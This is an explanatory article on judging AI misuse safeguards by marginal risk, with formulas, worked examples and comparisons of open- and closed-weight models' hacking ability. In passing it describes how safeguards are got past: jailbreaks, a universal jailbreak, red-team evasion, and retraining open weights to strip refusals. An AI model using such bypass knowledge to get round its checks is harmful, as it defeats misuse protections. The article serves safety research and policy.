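# Marginal risk and AI safeguards when other models offer the same capabilities

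## What does it mean to judge safeguards by marginal risk?

Marginal risk is the difference that an AI model, or a change to its safeguards, makes to the total risk of harm, compared with a stated baseline. The idea matters most for misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a weapon. Some developers argue that their efforts to prevent misuse reduce harm only to the extent that their model offers something a misuser could not get from a rival's model or from one that anyone can download. Whether they are right depends on facts about misusers and rival models, and on the choice of baseline, which developers often leave unstated.

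### What safeguards do, and what happens when the weights are public

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps control of the weights and lets people use the model only through a service, such as a chat application. Because every request passes through that service, the developer has several places to put safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse.

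Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests like this one. If a cleverly worded version gets past the training, a filter may catch the request or the answer. Monitoring software can detect a suspicious pattern over many conversations, and the developer can then ban the account. An identity check makes it harder for the same person to come back under another name. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to produce, calls this layering defence in depth, meaning that when one measure fails, another may hold. Failures are common, and one project the report cites gathered from the public more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

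Most of these safeguards no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model on their own computer, where there is no filter unless they install one, and the developer receives no logs and has no account to close. The refusal training remains in the weights, but a user can undo it by training the model further on examples of the behaviour it was supposed to avoid. The developer also cannot reverse the release, because people can keep and share existing copies even if the websites that distribute the model take it down.

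There are two partial exceptions. Some companies run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers. These companies know which models are in use, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

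### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. If criminals would carry out 1,000 serious intrusions in a year without a certain model and 1,010 with it, the absolute figure after its release is 1,010 and the model's marginal contribution is 10. The marginal figure is usually easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability, but a comparison can still be informative.

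*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for harms that AI would create, such as a system that escapes human control. It also recommends measuring the increase as a number of cases rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Even a count of extra cases leaves out the size of the total. A model that adds ten intrusions has the same marginal risk whether there would otherwise be 1,000 or 100,000, and that risk can be very small even when the total is unacceptable.

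### The argument in premises

The case against keeping a safeguard that rivals lack runs as follows.

1. A comparable model is available elsewhere, with weaker safeguards or none.
2. Misusers know of it and can use it.
3. The people whom this developer blocks will go there.
4. Therefore this developer's safeguards prevent little harm.

The first premise concerns the quality gap, the difference in success between the developer's model without safeguards and the best available alternative. Open-weight models trail closed-weight ones by an interval called the capability lag, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year in February 2026, so a false premise may become true within months. Two later sections test this premise: "How do researchers estimate what people could do without the model?" and "What happened after an open-weight model approached a restricted one?"

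Premise 2 depends on counterfactual availability, which is how easily a person denied one model could get the same help elsewhere. Anyone can download a file from a public website, but turning it into a working tool takes knowledge, time, money and effort, which together make up the friction of switching. The question "Can a better or easier product add harm when the capability already exists?" tests this premise. "Do people who are blocked move to another model?" tests premise 3, which depends on the displacement share, the fraction of blocked misusers who move to another model instead of giving up or falling back on ordinary tools.

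The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true, and "How is the harm a safeguard prevents calculated?" uses numbers to show how they combine. A developer who accepts the conclusion could still have reasons to keep the safeguard, which are discussed in "Is it a good reason to drop a safeguard that others offer the same help?"

Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Two of them, awareness of the rival model and ease of switching between models, correspond to premise 2, and they rate both as questionable. The third is that using the two models together gives a misuser no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Developers' usual version of the argument does not include this condition, so premises 1 to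 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false, because a misuser who already has the rival model might gain from a second one.

The argument also applies only to misuse. Someone who receives dangerous health advice from a chatbot was not looking for harmful advice and would not have gone elsewhere to find it. Williams and colleagues note that the risk of such accidents grows with the number of people exposed, whatever other companies do.

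### Where the idea came from

Marginal risk entered the AI debate as a test for open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asked how much risk open foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks, add for society relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers urged the same comparison, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. They complained that studies at the time often demonstrated a frightening output without making this comparison. For example, a language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that information was also available on the internet.

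The framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient as evidence of added risk.

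They also worked through two cases. They judged that open models added little marginal risk in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the models as well. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models made them easier to produce, because once somebody had adapted a model to depict a particular person, people with no skill could use it. The paper that made marginal risk a standard term therefore includes a case where models added considerable risk even though the capability already existed.

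Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It gives no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

In 2024, open models were judged mainly against older technology. Developers of closed models now also use open models as a baseline, to ask whether their own safeguards still achieve anything. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined marginal risk as the extent to which deploying or releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies", a definition that allows for both comparisons. Because the baseline includes existing models, every release changes the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that the increase from each release may look acceptable while the increases add up to a substantial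 rise in total risk.

### The choice of baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. In a pre-AI baseline, people have no modern AI, only tools such as web search. In practice, a developer may set this baseline at the technology of a given year, such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers can also compare a new model with their own previous one.

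All of these baselines are in use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. Its risk models start from attackers who make no significant use of AI, and marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes much the same inconsistency a year later, and contrasts it with older safety-critical industries, which mostly judge a system against a stable baseline.

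Suppose a developer gives novices a hacking task, and 60% succeed with the new model. Uplift is the increase in what people can achieve with the model compared with a baseline, so it depends on what the comparison group can use.

| Baseline | Success in the comparison group | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI: web search only | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| The developer's previous model | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
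| Post-AI: best model already available | 60% | 60% | none |

Each row is correct. The first measures how far this model takes a novice beyond ordinary tools. The last measures what the novice would lose if this model disappeared, assuming the novice would find the alternative and get it running. In the experiment, researchers give the comparison group the rival model, but outside it people have to obtain the model themselves. A developer who takes "no uplift" in the last row to mean "no added harm" has therefore assumed premises 2 and 3 without testing them.

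Suppose five more companies release models in turn, each 4 points better than the best before it. Success climbs from 60% to 80%, and uplift over web search from 50 points to 70, yet no company has to report an increase of more than 4 points. Chen and Alaga warn that a shift toward post-AI baselines could make each model appear safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and be ready, by the time aggregate risk is unacceptably high, to reduce it.

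A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares fixed and moving baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A standard fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a company may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide rules. It also doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline does, but it leads to what the Forum calls "risk creep", and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. The Forum didn't choose between the two. One option it raised is for each developer to promise to stay at least as strict as the current ecosystem. That would keep any single company from falling behind the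 rest, but the promise would weaken if the others loosened their safeguards. A developer can also combine the approaches. In 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk and a separate clause about rivals for its safeguards.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object to comparing a new model only with existing ones. They grant that such comparisons can be valuable, but some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards, and almost any release looks acceptable next to them. The comparison also treats open and closed models alike, although a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but can never recall an open one. They warn that, with more models every year, the practice could make total risk grow exponentially. They give no calculation for "exponential",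 but steady growth like the 4-point steps above is enough to support their objection.

Raman and colleagues criticize a policy, and the four-step argument can still hold even if they are right. One developer's safeguards may prevent little harm at a given time. But problems arise when every developer reasons this way, and they get worse if developers also reason about the future. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

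### A relative standard outside AI

European transport regulation has long used a relative standard called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. French law has a close counterpart called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"). A European rail rule lets an applicant justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one already in operation, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces this rule to GAME.

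The French rule comes with restrictions that the AI version lacks. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide for trams and metros from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, requires a reference system with at least two years of operation and a good safety record, so matching an unsafe system does not count. The applicant must also account for improvements in good practice since the reference system opened, so the standard tends to tighten over time.

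STRMTG also does not let the builder of a new tram line claim credit for drawing travellers out of road traffic. A tram somewhat less safe than its predecessors could still reduce total deaths if its passengers would otherwise have driven, but STRMTG holds that accepting this argument would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

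The parallel is imperfect because a freely available model can undo part of what a rival's safeguards achieve, if people blocked by those safeguards use it instead, whereas a dangerous tram in one city doesn't affect the brakes on a tram in another.

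## How is the harm a safeguard prevents calculated?

To find out how much harm a safeguard prevents, an analyst has to estimate how many people would do the harm anyway after the safeguard had stopped them from using this model. The calculation takes five quantities:

- B is the number of would-be misusers whom the safeguards block.
- p is the chance that one of them would succeed with this model if it had no safeguards.
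- q is the chance of success with the best alternative model.
- r is the chance of success with ordinary tools, such as web search. People who give up altogether never succeed, so counting them here lowers r.
- d is the displacement share, the fraction of blocked misusers who move to another model.

Without safeguards, B × p of these people would succeed. With safeguards, a share d of them move to the alternative and succeed at the rate q. The remaining 1 − d succeed at the rate r, so B × [dq + (1 − d)r] people succeed anyway. Subtracting the second number from the first and grouping the terms gives:

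harm prevented = B × [d(p − q) + (1 − d)(p − r)]

The d(p − q) term covers people who switch models and do worse because of the quality gap. The (1 − d)(p − r) term covers people who don't switch, because friction stops them or they have never heard of the alternative. The formula counts successful misuses, so an analyst multiplies by the average harm of a success to get a figure in deaths or dollars.

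### A worked example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose 1,000 people would try to use a model for serious hacking, and its safeguards block 900 of them. Each person would have a 4% chance of success using the model without safeguards, 3% using the best alternative model, and 1% using ordinary tools. Of the people blocked, 60% move to the alternative model.

Without safeguards, 40 of the 1,000 succeed. With them, 23.8 do:

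| Group | People | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the safeguards | 100 | 4% | 4.0 |
| Blocked, and switch to the alternative | 540 | 3% | 16.2 |
| Blocked, and don't switch | 360 | 1% | 3.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 23.8 |

The safeguards therefore prevent 40 − 23.8 = 16.2 successes. (The same figure appears in the second row by coincidence.) The quality gap accounts for 5.4 of them, because it lowers the chance of success by one percentage point for each of 540 people. Friction accounts for the other 10.8, because it lowers the chance by three percentage points for each of 360 people.

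In this example, ignoring the other model overestimates how many successes the safeguards prevent, but assuming that it fully replaces the safeguarded one is a larger error. The first approach assumes that all 900 people fall back on ordinary tools, which gives an estimate of 27 successes prevented. The second assumes that everyone uses the other model and does equally well with it, which gives an estimate of zero.

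The next table shows the number of successes prevented for other values of d and q, with everything else unchanged.

| | q = 2% | q = 3% | q = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 20% | 25.2 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| d = 60% | 21.6 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| d = 90% | 18.9 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| d = 100% | 18.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

If the alternative becomes exactly as good as this model but still only 60% of people switch, the safeguards prevent 10.8 successes. If everyone switches but the alternative stays at 3%, they prevent 9. They prevent no successes only if the alternative is just as good and everyone switches to it.

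Rearranging the formula shows why. The alternative cancels a fraction of the safeguards' effect equal to d × (q − r)/(p − r), which is the share of people who switch multiplied by how far the alternative takes them from ordinary tools toward what this model could do. In the example, the fraction is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the safeguards keep 60% of the 27. If r is below p and q is no higher than p, the fraction reaches 1 only when d and (q − r)/(p − r) both equal 1. If each is 90%, their product is 81%, and the safeguards keep 19% of their effect.

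A developer could fairly argue for dropping a safeguard if its remaining effect is small, but the size of that effect depends on how much harm each success does. With both figures at 90%, the safeguards prevent about five successes, which would do much more harm if each disabled a hospital's computers than if each stole a mailing list.

### Skill, and the use of two models together

The formula uses averages, which can hide a link between skill and switching. Suppose the 540 people who switch are more skilled, with a 5.5% chance of success with this model and 4.5% with the alternative. The 360 who don't switch have a 1.75% chance with this model and 0.5% with ordinary tools. The averages over all 900 people can still be 4% with this model, 3% with the alternative and 1% with ordinary tools. Yet the safeguards prevent only 9.9 successes, because the people whom friction keeps from switching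 were unlikely to succeed even with this model. Such a link seems likely in hacking, since getting an open-weight model to run well takes some of the same knowledge.

Safeguards prevent more harm if misusers gain from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is likely. In that case, p has to be the chance of success with this model and the alternative together. If each model gives a 4% chance alone and the pair gives 5%, the safeguards prevent 9 successes even if all 900 people switch to an equally good rival.

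### Safeguards that cost time

Someone whose request the model refuses can reword it, try a trick from an online forum or open another account, and a patient person may get through in the end. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it assumes that a safeguard either stops a person or lets them through with no extra time or effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a safeguard by how much time it adds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The one in the paper is for a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant with safeguards keeps risk below a set threshold. The misusers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

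The calculation needs two curves. The time-cost curve gives the chance of success for a novice who spends a given amount of time. The other curve describes willingness to spend time, meaning how long different novices will keep trying before they stop. In slightly changed notation, the risk in any situation is:

risk = a × H × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, H is the average harm of a success, s(t) is the time-cost curve, and f(t) describes how many novices will spend time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all novices.

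The developer first estimates existing risk, using the time-cost curve for people without the assistant. (The paper's printed equation for this step uses the curve for the unguarded assistant, but the surrounding definitions indicate that it should be the curve for people without the assistant.) The developer then estimates the risk before mitigation by repeating the calculation for a version of the assistant that answers every request.

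The developer then tests the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm, and a red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 against what the assistant would have given without safeguards, and records how long the red team took. Enforcing every account ban would slow the test down, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban instead. It sets the size of the penalty using a separate test of how people get around identity checks.

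The results shift the time-cost curve. Suppose a novice needs 60 requests and makes two a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. If getting those 60 requests past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 75. Anyone who would have stopped between day 30 and day 75 never reaches it. The model then calculates the risk after mitigation from the shifted curve and the same assumptions about how long people are willing to spend. Uplift, the model's final output, is that risk minus existing risk.

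This example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so each percentage in the last column is what an unguarded assistant would give in half the time.

| Time the novice spends | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 600 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
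| 2 months | 300 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 months | 100 | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Successes per year | | 7 | 42 | 12 |

The guarded assistant has an uplift of 12 − 7 = 5 successes a year, which a developer would compare with its risk threshold. The safeguards prevent 42 − 12 = 30 successes a year, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep them.

A time-based model can also show what happens when safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In their illustrative run, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore have had enough time. There would not be enough time if an attack took only a few days, and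 they treat such harms as an open problem.

### What changes when other AI models are already available

Clymer and colleagues are not quite consistent about existing risk, the starting point for the calculation. Their summary describes it as the risk if "the AI assistant is not deployed", which could leave rival models in use. Their formal definition is "No AI assistant deployed", which, taken literally, excludes rival models.

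Suppose the example above also includes an open-weight rival. Counting setup time, novices who use it have a 1% chance of success after one month, 4% after two and 10% after four. If all of them know about it and can use it, existing risk is 28 successes a year instead of 7.

If the developer replaces 7 with 28 and changes nothing else, the guarded assistant has an uplift of 12 − 28 = −16, as if its release had taken the rival away from people. The risk after mitigation has to change too. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices who run into a safeguard make the same requests in the same order and spend more time on evasion. With a rival available, novices can switch to it, and in this example they have a better chance with the rival than with the guarded assistant, however long they keep trying. All 1,000 use the rival and 28 succeed, whether or not the developer releases the guarded assistant.

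The guarded assistant therefore provides no uplift over the rival, but its safeguards still prevent 42 − 28 = 14 successes, because novices would do better with the unguarded assistant than with the rival. "No uplift over existing models" can be true of a model with its safeguards on without being a reason to remove them. To decide whether to remove them, the developer has to compare the unguarded version with the rival.

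A rival also limits what stronger safeguards can achieve. Without the rival, perfect safeguards would cut successes from 12 to 7. With a rival that everyone can use, even perfect safeguards could not cut them below 28, because people stop trying to evade a safeguard once it is quicker to get the help elsewhere. If only half of the novices can use the rival, there are 20 successes when the assistant is guarded, and the safeguards prevent 22.

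### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Two papers from December 2025, led by the research group SaferAI, estimate the added risk from AI in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines.

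This structure lets the researchers separate three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. The researchers had no single equation for target uplift, so they looked for signs of it by comparing pairs of scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small and on large companies.

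The formula at the start of this section covers only efficacy. It keeps the number of would-be misusers fixed, although an easier tool may attract more of them, and it gives every success the same average harm. Leaving out these other factors can change the result a lot because all the factors are multiplied together. If AI doubles the chance of success and raises the number of attacks by half, the number of successful attacks triples.

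With the best models of October 2025, the estimates showed efficacy uplift in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume uplift was largest for amateur invoice fraud and for data theft with purchased passwords. The evidence for target uplift was mixed. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of it. In the infrastructure scenarios, the number of attackers rose more for large sites than for small ones, but successful attacks on large sites rose less. The researchers describe all these numbers as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

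Most of the statistics behind the pre-AI baseline cover the two or three years before the study, when few attackers used AI. In the formula's terms, the study compares p with r and does not include q.

Safeguards do not appear in the calculation either, because the researchers assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They suggest later versions could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets such access. That chance would have to cover every model of similar ability, with allowance for differences in quality. If it covered only one company's model, the calculation would repeat the mistake of ignoring the alternative, which gave 27 instead of 16.2 in the worked example.

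### How experts supply the numbers

Almost no data connects an AI system's test scores to the number of real attacks, so the researchers asked experts for estimates. The researchers ranked tasks from the benchmarks Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities) by difficulty. An expert imagines an AI system that can solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty, then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to write working malware.

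Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts first estimate alone, then discuss one another's reasoning in a workshop, then estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the second set of estimates. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The result is a spread of possible annual losses.

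The process takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the model's uplift estimates for implausible values.

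Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches errors in the baseline. They gave a reviewer twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved one reviewer and a familiar kind of attack. Estimates of what a future AI system would add are harder to check because there is no record to compare them with.

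### Which inputs are guesses, and how much they matter

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the safety case, lists the inputs to the time-cost model: red-team results, tests of dangerous capabilities, and threat modelling (expert analysis of who might attack and how). Only the time needed to evade the safeguards comes directly from an experiment. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm a successful attempt would do, the novices' patience, and their chances of success without the assistant. Experts also estimate the novices' chances with the unguarded assistant, but capability tests inform that estimate. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

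The inputs to the simpler formula are a similar mixture.

| Input | What researchers can measure | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| B | How often a red team gets past the safeguards | How many people would try to misuse the model |
| p | The unguarded model's performance on tests | How test performance translates into real harm |
| q | The alternative's performance on the same tests | The same, and how well misusers could run the alternative |
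| r | Success with web search in experiments, and past attack rates | How many failed attacks nobody reported |
| d | Some switching, where it leaves traces | What most people do after a developer blocks them |

Even the record of past attacks is incomplete. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that attackers rarely publish their failures, and that companies that fear for their reputation may not report an attack.

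The same paper gives some idea of how large the errors can be. In the ransomware scenario, the nine human experts and the simulated ones largely agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. When all the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The method can also get the direction wrong. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the average down.

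Some errors matter more than others when making decisions about safeguards. If the worked example had 10,000 would-be misusers instead of 1,000, the safeguards would be more valuable, preventing 162 successes instead of 16.2, but the alternative would still cancel 40% of their effect. Errors in d and q change that percentage. An analyst who knew only that d was between 20% and 90%, and q between 2% and 4%, could estimate that the safeguards prevent anywhere from 2.7 to 25.2 successes.

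The cautious choice of assumptions is not obvious either. Clymer and colleagues handle uncertainty by choosing assumptions that overstate the risk from the assistant, while warning that doing this too much amounts to "crying wolf". But a high estimate of what people can do with other models makes the safeguards look less useful, so a developer who wants to avoid removing a useful safeguard by mistake should lean toward low values of q and d.

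The quality gap is hard to measure directly when successes are rare. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to reliably tell a 4% chance of success from a 3% chance. For some attackers, such as a state's best hackers, no realistic experiment is possible.

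## How do researchers estimate what people could do without the model?

Someone blocked by a developer can use another model or search the web instead. To estimate how well these alternatives would work, researchers can give several models the same tasks and compare the scores, or recruit people, give some of them AI, and see how far each group gets. Model tests are quick enough to repeat with every release, but they don't measure how well people would do with a model's help. Trials with people take months, and the main ones have compared AI with web search, not with another AI model.

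### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of how well open-weight and closed-weight models can hack. The two open-weight models were GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek respectively. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

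The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

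GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed-weight models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can practise an attack from start to finish. This one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model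 seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The simulated network has no defenders, so even a complete run would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

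The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro in the other.

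These prices matter because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20, and each attempt is independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts. Extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can't do at all. But when a model succeeds only some of the time, comparing models at equal tokens understates what an attacker could do with a cheap one.

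AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns against using the lag to predict when open-weight models will match the closed-weight models of April 2026. Two of those closed-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

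### Why other tests give other lags

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

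chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results at once, which puts every model on one scale. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to Opus 4.6's, as AISI also found with its narrow tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability, which also covers software engineering, science and mathematics, was close to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

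Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the top open-weight model in October, with a score of 160. It scored between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind closed-weight models. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed-weight models of October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

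| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects, combined score | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
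| Epoch AI | All subjects, combined score | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

CAISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall capability, while Epoch AI's suggest the reverse. The two organisations tested different models at different times, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured the gap.

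One cause is the length of the tasks. If one model gets each step of an attack right 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, they will look similar in a test of single steps. But the first has a 19% chance of getting 32 steps right in a row, and the second has a 3% chance. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 trailed further on the network attack than on the narrow tasks.

Easy tests hide differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Both scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for the better model to score higher.

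Public tests can overstate a model's ability because the questions, or very similar ones, may be in its training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote.

The lag also depends on which dates are used. AISI counts from the release of the closed-weight model to the release of the open-weight model that matches it. Mantell and Stewart count back from the date of their newsletter. If an open-weight model has been out for two months, the second method gives a lag two months longer, and that lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out.

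### From a lag in months to a quality gap

AISI measured the lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. A developer who is deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs the quality gap instead, and a short lag can go with a large gap if closed-weight models have improved quickly in the meantime. These are some of CAISI's scores from July 2026, with the filters and other outer safeguards on the closed-weight models switched off:

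| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
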